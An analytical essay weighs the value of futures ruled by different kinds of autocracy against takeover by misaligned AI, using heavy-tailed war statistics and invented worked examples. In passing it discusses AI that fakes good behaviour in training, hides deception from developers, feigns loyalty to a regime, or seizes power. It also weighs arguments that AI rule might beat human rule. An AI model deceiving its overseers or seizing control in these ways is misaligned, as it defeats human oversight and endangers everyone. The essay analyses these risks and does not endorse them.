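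Clauset illustrates this by imagining that Americans' heights followed a power law with the same average as now, about 1.7 metres. About 180 million people would be 17 centimetres tall, and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building. A researcher who measured a few hundred people would probably conclude that the average was much lower than it is, and she could not tell from her data that she was wrong.

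A historian who samples dictatorships has the same difficulty, because her estimate of the average depends almost entirely on how many revolutionary regimes she happens to pick. Suppose she picks 20 regimes at random from the historical column of the example, where the true average is −28.5. She has a 36% chance of picking no revolutionary regime, which would put her estimate at about 23, and a 26% chance of picking two or more, which would put it at about −80 or lower.

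Trends are just as hard to judge. Large wars, which Clauset defines as those with at least 26,625 battle deaths, began about once every six years between 1823 and 1939, and about once every 13 years between 1940 and 2003. That drop could be due to chance. When Clauset simulated histories in which the underlying risk never changed, 62% of them contained a period at least as long and as peaceful as the one after 1940. He estimates that the pattern would have to continue for about another century before we could distinguish it from chance. China's fairly restrained record since 1979 is shorter and comes from a single country.

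An average of past cases is also likely to be too optimistic if the worst possible case has not happened yet. Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, studied 565 conflicts from the last two thousand years, including Stalin's and Mao's violence against their own people. They scaled the deaths to today's population, so a war that killed 1% of humanity in the year 800 counts as 72 million deaths.

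No war can kill more people than there are, so the true average can't be infinite. Cirillo and Taleb therefore fitted a curve that ends at the world's population and used it to calculate the average. For conflicts with at least 145,000 deaths on this scale, the fitted average was about 37 million deaths, compared with 18 million for the recorded conflicts. The fitted average is higher because it includes possible wars deadlier than any in their data, where no conflict killed more than 19% of humanity.

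Their finding that the tail is heavy seems solid. It held in more than 99% of the tests that randomly removed up to a tenth of the larger conflicts. The figure of 37 million is much less certain, because it depends on how the curve behaves far beyond any war on record. For autocracies with AI dominance, we have no curve to extend. Data on war deaths can't prove that the values of possible futures are heavy-tailed, but they are a good reason not to assume that an average of familiar cases will be close to the truth.

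### Extremes within each type

Research on wars suggests that putting the dangerous regimes into their own category would only partly solve the problem. *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (Clauset, Walter and colleagues, 2025) separates civil wars from wars between states. The average civil war after 1946 caused about 21,000 battle deaths, and the average interstate war about 93,000. But each group has its own extremes. In another dataset, which gives deaths year by year, the median civil war caused 684 deaths, while the Chinese civil war caused more than a million from 1946 onwards.

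Clauset and colleagues found that very large wars usually become large by escalating. In civil wars, the number of deaths in a year was about as likely to rise tenfold, or even a hundredfold, the next year as to fall by the same factor, although the largest civil wars tended to de-escalate. So even if we know what kind of war it is and how it began, we are still very uncertain about how many people it will kill.

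The same could be true of regimes. Suppose nine in ten revolutionary regimes would produce a future worth −50, and the tenth would produce one worth −9,550. The average is still −1,000. A historian with 20 revolutionary regimes to study would have a 12% chance of finding none of the terrible ones. She would then value the whole type at −50, and even though she had sorted the regimes correctly, her total with historical weights would be 19 instead of −28.5.

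The other types also have extremes. A theocracy might spend its resources on shrines and pilgrimages, or it might build a hell for unbelievers. These outcomes differ so much that a single value of −20 for theocracies describes neither. At most, separating types moves some of the uncertainty from the weights to the values, where it is easier to overlook.

### The case against fine sorting

There have been too few autocracies to divide them into many more than four types. Combining the four purposes in the table with Weeks's four kinds of restraint, for example, gives 16 groups. If the 20 revolutionary regimes were spread evenly among their four groups, each would contain five. If none of the five in one group had committed mass murder, that would be weak evidence that such regimes are safe, because five regimes that each had a 45% chance of committing it would all avoid it one time in 20.

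Even broad comparisons can rest on a few countries. In *Social Revolution and Authoritarian Durability*, Lachapelle, Levitsky and colleagues (2020) checked whether revolutionary regimes still looked durable after they dropped the longest-lived ones. With controls for whether a party, an army, a monarch or a personal dictator ruled, the result was no longer statistically significant once they had dropped four of the 355 regimes (Mexico, the Soviet Union, China and Vietnam). Without those controls, it remained significant after they dropped six. This is a harsh test, because removing the longest-lived members of any group makes the group look less durable, but few claims about subtypes of dictatorship would pass even the version without controls.

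Researchers also assign labels after they know what happened. Calling the Khmer Rouge genocidal revolutionaries helps with forecasting only if someone could have applied that label in April 1975, when they took power. Otherwise researchers are sorting regimes by how they turned out, and the worst category will have done the most harm by definition.

Experts disagree about how to label regimes, even with hindsight. *A Discreet Critique of Discrete Regime Type Data* (Wilson, 2014) compared three widely used datasets of regime types. Swapping one dataset for another in an existing analysis of how civil conflicts begin led to different predictions, which were also sensitive to a few unusual cases. Researchers sometimes disagree even about whether a country was an autocracy. Park Chung-hee seized power in South Korea in 1961, won a reasonably democratic election in 1963, and declared martial law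 in 1972. The Loop's *Before categorising autocracies, we need to count them accurately* finds that six common datasets classify the country inconsistently over this period.

Regimes also change type. With the values in the example, China would have been worth −1,000 in 1958, when Mao launched the Great Leap Forward, and 40 in 1978, when the same party turned to economic growth. Someone who predicted in 1958 that China would stay revolutionary would have been badly wrong, and it may also be wrong to expect it to stay developmental now. Althaus and colleagues argue that an authoritarian state can become totalitarian fairly easily, since its ruler only has to strengthen the controls he already has.

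Some political scientists have responded by replacing categories with scores. The Comparative Politics Newsletter (2014) describes a method by Joseph Wright that combines 25 variables and lets a country's scores change from year to year. His example was Communist China. The later *The latent characteristics that structure autocratic rule* identifies three such scores, for party dominance, military rule and personalism. Scores can record how China changed under Mao and Deng without treating it as two different regimes. But these scores measure who holds power, and we can learn little from them about what the rulers want. We also can't use them to predict what a regime will be like decades from now.

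The most serious problem is that no past regime has had the power that AI dominance would give. A regime that ruled the whole world and killed a fifth of its people, as the Khmer Rouge did in Cambodia, would kill about 1.6 billion. The size of their countries and the strength of their neighbours limited the harm the worst past regimes could do, so even a perfect record of those regimes would not show how bad the worst case could be. Cirillo and Taleb similarly note that a war in ancient Italy could not hurt anyone in Australia.

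Kleptocrats and developmental autocrats might also behave more alike once nobody could remove them. If so, a detailed classification of past regimes would include distinctions that no longer mattered.

### When sorting helps

These objections do not justify going back to a single average. An average also requires deciding which governments count as autocracies, and it assumes that they all have the same chance of dominance, which is false. China has so much more computing power than Iran that a tenfold error in either figure would not change which of them is more likely to reach dominance. Sorting autocracies by type improves an estimate when the differences between types are larger than our errors in measuring them, as they are here.

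Dividing autocracies into types is also more useful when we can recognise a type in advance and have independent evidence that it affects behaviour. Whether colleagues can remove a leader meets these conditions reasonably well. Outsiders can often find out, and boss regimes started more conflicts than other regimes in several studies. "Fanatical" meets them less well because people disagree about which regimes deserve the label, but rulers who publish plans to exterminate their enemies give us good evidence before they act on those plans.

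We can test whether a finer distinction is worth making by changing the uncertain numbers and seeing how much the total changes. If dividing kleptocracies into those with oil and those without changes their average value by 10 points, the total changes by 0.8. Raising the weight of revolutionary regimes from 0.5% to 1%, at the expense of developmental ones, lowers the total by 5.2. We can't determine from any historical record which of those two weights is right, so treating kleptocracies more carefully would only make the answer look more accurate than it is.

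In this example, the risk that a developmental autocracy turns revolutionary matters far more than any distinction among the weaker regimes. Studying the leading contenders would therefore improve the estimate most. Knowing whether Xi Jinping's colleagues can still remove him, or what AI systems would do if a president gave them an illegal order, would be more useful than a better classification of fifty small dictatorships.

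Reporting several totals, each with the assumption behind it, would also be more honest than reporting only 31.9. The total is 22.5 if 1% of developmental autocracies would turn revolutionary, and −14.9 if 5% would. Two people could agree on every other number in the table and still disagree about this percentage, and there are too few past cases to show which of them is right.

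## How each kind of autocracy compares with misaligned AI

To decide whether to race ahead with AI, a government needs to compare a total of 31.9 or −28.5 with the value of losing control to misaligned AI. People disagree about that value at least as much as they disagree about dictators. Some expect such AI to kill everyone, and others think it might treat people better than a human ruler would.

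### Why a human ruler might be worse

Davidson (2025) leans towards the second view in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, which he calls a rough note. Evolution favoured selfishness and cruelty in our ancestors whenever these gave them an advantage, and people still often benefit from behaving badly. AI developers can choose which behaviour to reward, and they can watch an AI's actions, and to some extent its reasoning, far more closely than society can watch a person. The models of early 2025 also seemed to him kinder, more patient and more honest than people.

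But most AI systems and most people would never seize power, so we should compare only those that would. This could reverse the result, because we know much less about the values of future AI than about human values. As an invented example, suppose we score how good a person's or an AI's values are. People's scores follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Our guesses about AI follow one with an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 3. Any person or AI that scores below −2 seizes power. AI scores higher on average, but among those that seize power, AI systems average −3.6 and people average −2.4. The AI that takes over is then probably worse than the person who does.

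Davidson thinks this picture is too simple because whether an AI seizes power depends mostly on whether it accepts human control, and only partly on how good its goals are. Developers might give it good goals but fail to make it accept control. Suppose the two traits have a correlation of only 0.3 in AI but 0.8 in people, because people who grab power tend to be narcissistic and ruthless. If the same shares of AI systems and people seize power as before, the AI systems that do so average −0.4 and the people −1.9, so the human ruler is worse after all.

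He adds that people are more likely than AI to be sadistic or vengeful, and more likely to make disastrous mistakes, although a ruler who took an AI's advice could avoid most of those mistakes. His main doubt about his conclusion is that future systems may learn mostly by completing tasks in automated environments, which reward habits like making steady progress and not wasting resources. An AI with only those habits might use the whole future for something of no value to anyone.

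### If alignment is hard

One commenter on the LessWrong forum's copy of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* thought its argument was right if alignment is easy and wrong if it is hard, and he expected alignment to get harder as developers relied more on rewarding AI for results. Another noted that a capable AI might only be faking good behaviour in training, in which case the kindness of current models would be little evidence of what a much more capable one would do with power.

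A third commenter doubts that humans would recognise the goals such an AI ended up with. Networks often learn something other than what their trainers wanted. For example, one that was supposed to identify tumours learned to identify rulers. Researchers can usually work out what went wrong in a case that simple, but may not be able to in a very complex system.

The harder alignment is, the more likely an AI takeover is and the worse it would be, so the average takeover is worse than it might seem. Suppose alignment is equally likely to be easy or hard, and futures are scored on a scale where an empty future is worth 0 and a good, free one 100. If alignment is easy, the chance of a takeover is 1% and the future that follows is worth 50. If alignment is hard, the chance is 9% and the future is worth 0. Nine in ten takeovers then happen in the hard case, so the average takeover is worth 5, rather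 than the 25 that comes from weighting the two cases equally.

There is also a reason to assign misaligned AI a higher value. Extra alignment work makes a difference mainly when developers would otherwise have narrowly failed. An AI that is only slightly misaligned is more likely to keep some human values, so the takeovers this work prevents may be milder than average.

### Would anyone survive?

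A misaligned AI might kill people because they were in its way. Hardly any human wants humanity to die out, so one commenter on *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* thinks extinction is much more likely under an AI takeover than a human one. Another replies that no human has ever been able to manage without other people. Hitler needed millions of people to work and fight for him, and if he could have replaced them with machines, he might have killed more than 95% of humanity.

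The first commenter answers that most of what people want, beyond food and shelter, involves other people, whether they want love or submission. This is probably true of most dictators, though some might come to prefer the company of AI. He also argues that even a small, powerless population might one day recover, which extinction would rule out. This is an advantage of human rule, but that advantage shrinks as AI locks a regime in more securely.

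An AI might also spare people because they are useful to it. Thompson (2025) applies Olson's argument about bandits to a misaligned superintelligence that wants wealth. If people can flee to a rival AI, competition limits how much either AI takes. If they can't, the AI has an encompassing interest in what they produce, so it behaves like a rational autocrat. Even an AI with no long-term stake may prefer trading to stealing, because people can withhold future output. In a simple model, he finds that surprisingly weak conditions are enough to prevent total plunder.

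This argument relies on human work being valuable, as it was for Olson's warlords. Suppose an AI could take 10 a year from a town, or earn 100 a year by covering the same land with data centres. It would gain nothing by sparing the town. Most towns may be in this position once machines do nearly every job better than people.

If an AI cared even a little about people, that might protect them better than being useful to it, because sparing them would take few of its resources. Earth receives about one part in two billion of the Sun's light, so an AI that captured all the rest could leave Earth its share and give up almost nothing. The danger would be greatest early on, when the AI still needed Earth's resources or feared that people might stop it.

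If a misaligned AI left Earth alone, someone who cares mainly about people alive today and their families might consider that better than rule by most dictators. Someone who also counts the trillions of people who could have lived elsewhere would consider nearly everything lost, unless the AI did something worthwhile with the rest of the universe, such as having good experiences of its own. Guesses about how much of the possible value a misaligned AI would achieve range from almost none to about 30%.

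### Whose rule the arguments describe

Davidson compares AI with "a human" and says little about institutions. His claim that power attracts the worst people fits boss and strongman regimes, and fits the leader of an AI-enabled coup best. It fits a party committee less well, since members can block one another's private cruelties, and it hardly fits a hereditary king, who didn't have to compete for power.

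Even for coups, the selection may be weaker than it used to be. Someone who seizes power with AI might need more technical understanding, and less appetite for dominating people, than Lenin did. Better security at AI companies would also improve the mix of humans who might end up in charge. A commenter on *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* points out that if thieves can steal a leading model, its new owners will be people who were willing and able to break into a large company or a government.

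*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, by Althaus and colleagues, distinguishes between autocracies. It argues that the worst futures may come from fanatics whose AI obeys them, but it describes today's Chinese government as a pragmatic technocracy, far from truly fanatical. People who debate whether China or the United States should lead in AI also discuss a specific autocracy rather than an average of all of them. Their more likely mistake is to assume that China's current government is the one that would rule for centuries.

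So the complaint that people treat all autocracies alike is fair only against some of these positions, mainly those about human takeover in general.

### Developmental autocracies and kleptocracies

A developmental autocracy would keep most people alive and fairly comfortable, which is much better than extinction. Some people expect this of a future led by China. They think that AI could help a planned economy avoid blunders like the Great Leap Forward and that the average person would live quite well.

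They still think such a future would lose most of its potential value. In recent centuries, people extended their moral concern to slaves, women and, to some degree, animals, often because critics were free to argue with those in power. The Chinese Communist Party allows little such criticism. If most future minds are digital, the biggest moral question may be how to treat them, and a government that silences critics could get the answer permanently wrong. Taiwan has a similar culture but a democratic government, which suggests that the obstacle is the party rather than Chinese values.

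Suppose the best possible future is worth 100, a comfortable dictatorship is worth 0.1, and extinction caused by misaligned AI is worth 0. Anyone who accepts these values should care a great deal about the chance of a free future, and hardly at all about whether dictatorship or extinction replaces it. But someone who cares mainly about people alive today will see an enormous difference between the two.

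For a kleptocracy, the main uncertainty is what happens to the resources the ruler doesn't want. One commenter on *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* thinks dictators often have terrible plans for the people around them but seldom care about other galaxies, so most of the universe could turn out fairly well. Another objects that someone who wanted to live as long as possible might seize distant matter just to store its energy.

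If the kleptocrat leaves most resources alone, later generations could still use them, whereas an AI with unlimited wants would already have taken them. In the earlier example, a kleptocratic future was worth 15. If it had a 20% chance of eventually giving way to a free one, it would be worth 0.8 × 15 + 0.2 × 100 = 32, which is far better than extinction.

### Theocracies and revolutionary regimes

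A mild theocracy would probably be better than an AI that killed everyone, but it might waste nearly as much of the future's potential value. Althaus and colleagues call fanatics' preferences "fussy" because they condemn many ways of living. Some religious fundamentalists object to divorce, most books and music. Rulers like these might regard happy digital minds as an abomination and refuse to create any.

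A small risk of deliberate cruelty could outweigh the benefit of keeping people alive. Suppose a theocracy is worth 20 if it never builds a hell for unbelievers and −1,000 if it does. It is better than a misaligned AI worth 5 only if the chance of a hell is below about 1.5%. The earlier value of −20 for theocracies corresponds to a chance of about 4%. Nobody knows whether the true chance is above or below 1.5%, and it surely differs between, say, Saudi Arabia and ISIS.

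Violent revolutionary regimes are the clearest case in which misaligned AI looks better than the autocracy. An AI with strange goals might kill people, but it has no obvious reason to keep them alive in order to hurt them. If such a regime controls the AI, good alignment makes things worse, because a disobedient AI might have done something other than what the regime wanted.

An AI that acted on what its ruler would want if he knew more might be no better, since fanatics may not change their minds on reflection. Althaus and colleagues imagine a theocratic leader who gains control of a superintelligent AI in 2040, after having thousands of people tortured and executed. To change his mind, the AI would have to convince him that his life's work was a series of pointless atrocities. An AI trying to please him might spare him that and instead make the world fit his beliefs.

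They suggest that even without orders, an AI that tries to confirm its user's beliefs might build the heaven and hell that his scripture describes. Engineers would call this AI misaligned, since nobody asked for a hell, but its cruelty would come from the believer it was trying to please. So the value of misaligned AI depends partly on who builds it, and a failed attempt by fanatics could be much worse than one by a commercial laboratory.

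### How much risk to accept

Suppose that racing ahead with AI lowers the chance of authoritarian dominance by *a* and raises the chance of misaligned AI takeover by *m*, and that a free future makes up the difference. Let F, A and M be the values of a free, an authoritarian and a misaligned future. Racing then gains a(F − A) and loses m(F − M), so it is worthwhile only if

m/a < (F − A)/(F − M)

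The table shows this limit for the invented values from the earlier example, with F = 100. The last column uses a much more favourable view of misaligned AI, like the one Davidson finds plausible.

| | A | Limit if M = 5 | Limit if M = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average weighted by history | −28.5 | 1.35 | 2.57 |
| Average weighted by chance of dominance | 31.9 | 0.72 | 1.36 |
| The same, if 3% of developmental autocracies turn revolutionary | 3.82 | 1.01 | 1.92 |
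| Developmental | 40 | 0.63 | 1.20 |
| Kleptocratic | 15 | 0.89 | 1.70 |
| Theocratic | −20 | 1.26 | 2.40 |
| Revolutionary | −1,000 | 11.6 | 22 |

A limit of 0.72 means we should accept at most 7.2 percentage points of extra misalignment risk to cut the chance of authoritarian dominance by 10 points. The limit is above 1 whenever the autocracy is worse than the misaligned AI.

Using the historical average instead of the better-weighted one raises the limit from 0.72 to 1.35. This changes the conclusion for someone who thinks racing adds one point of misalignment risk for each point of authoritarian risk it removes, but not for someone who thinks it adds a tenth of a point or five points. Estimates of *m* and *a* could easily differ by that much. The choice of average has a larger effect if the worst regimes are even worse. If a revolutionary future is worth −10,000, the limit rises from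 1.19 to about 6.1.

A should also be the value of dominance by the autocracies that the policy stops. Controls on chip exports to China, for example, hardly change North Korea's tiny chance of dominance. If China stays developmental, the right limit is 0.63, and the brutality of other dictatorships shouldn't raise it.

The value of 100 for a free future is also debatable, especially for someone who is neither American nor Chinese, like the person who asked *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?* One commenter predicts that China would share the wealth from AI more equally than the United States, where the rich have captured much of the growth of recent decades. Another points out that Xi opposes what he calls "welfarism" and prefers investing in industry to helping consumers, while American voters could change course at the next election. If an American-led future is worth only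 60, the limit of 0.72 falls to 0.51, because we would gain less by taking the extra risk.

### When racing makes both dangers worse

Racing might not reduce the chance of authoritarian dominance. If the United States speeds up and China responds by doing the same, neither gains an advantage, and both have less time to make their AI safe. In that case *a* is zero and *m* is positive, so racing isn't justified however bad A is.

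A race could also raise the risk of a coup at home, because a government in a hurry may put AI in charge of weapons before anyone has checked whom it obeys. Suppose racing lowers the chance of Chinese dominance by 3 points and adds 1 point of misalignment risk. With China worth 40, expected value rises by 0.03 × 60 − 0.01 × 95 = 0.85. If racing also adds 2 points to the chance of a new American autocracy worth −28.5, we subtract 0.02 × 128.5 = 2.57, which leaves −1.72, so the race does more harm than good.

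One commenter on *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?* notes that hardly anyone gets to choose which country builds powerful AI. A more realistic choice is whether China builds it three to six months after the United States or six to 12 months after. Export controls could widen that gap by slowing China, without making American companies go faster. They would lower the risks of both autocratic dominance and misaligned AI if the companies used the extra months for safety work, but not if they used them to compete with one another.

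### Would China be more likely to lose control?

Several commenters in the same discussion think a Chinese lead would make misaligned AI takeover more likely. They argue that China has far fewer researchers working on how to control superintelligent AI, no free press to expose a near miss, and courts and voters that can do little to stop a reckless project. One commenter cites the government's suppression of information about the origins of Covid as an example. Another replies that the best laboratories publish little in any country.

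China has a larger AI safety community than some commenters suggest. A 2024 report by Concordia AI, which one commenter cites, describes Chinese discussion of AI risks, including human extinction. That year, the prominent computer scientists Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin joined Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio in warning about extreme risks from AI. But the field is still much smaller in China than in the United States.

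The size of China's lead would also matter. Since the United States is ahead now, any Chinese lead would probably be small, and both countries would then be racing at the most dangerous moment. An American lead could be larger, which would leave more time for caution. But the Chinese government could more easily stop its own companies from racing one another.

Some people argue that the Chinese Communist Party's fear of losing power makes it safer, because a government that will not tolerate a rival has a strong reason to watch for an AI that might become one. Beijing has also been willing to slow AI down for other reasons. It discouraged companies from buying American chips that Washington had approved, and it has publicised court rulings that protect workers whose employers replaced them with AI. These choices suggest that Chinese leaders put some other goals ahead of speed, but they don't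 prove that the government would stop a dangerous project, since the first was about independence from American suppliers and the second about jobs.

The party may be worse at detecting a danger than at reacting to one. Officials in authoritarian states often hide bad news, as Soviet officials did after the explosion at Chernobyl. In December 2019, the doctor Li Wenliang warned colleagues in Wuhan about a new illness, and the police reprimanded him for spreading rumours. An engineer who noticed that an AI was deceiving its developers would have to tell the party privately and hope that someone senior would listen. The party's vigilance would help least against an AI that pretended to be loyal, which is the kind most likely to take over.

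Training models to repeat the official line might also teach them to deceive. DeepSeek's models sometimes mention politically sensitive facts in their reasoning but leave them out of their answers. However, tests so far have not shown that Chinese models are unusually good at deceiving people. The concern is more serious for fanatical regimes, whose doctrine conflicts with more facts. Althaus and colleagues suggest that an AI built for fanatics would need accurate beliefs to be useful, so it might learn to profess the doctrine while privately reasoning from evidence. Its rulers would then find it very hard to distinguish this useful pretence from dangerous deception.

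Even if the party's fear did make a Chinese lead safer, that would rarely be enough to make it preferable to an American one. If Chinese developers would never lose control of their AI, a future under a dominant China would be worth 31.9, and an American lead would produce a free future unless American developers lost control, then the American lead would be better unless American developers had more than a 72% chance of losing control, the limit in the table. If Chinese dominance were worth −28.5, the American lead would be better even if American developers were certain to lose control.

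Some people put the risk above 72%. But most of them think alignment is too hard for anyone to solve in a hurry, so they expect Chinese developers to lose control as well. They see the comparison as a reason to slow both countries down, and care much less about which country is ahead.
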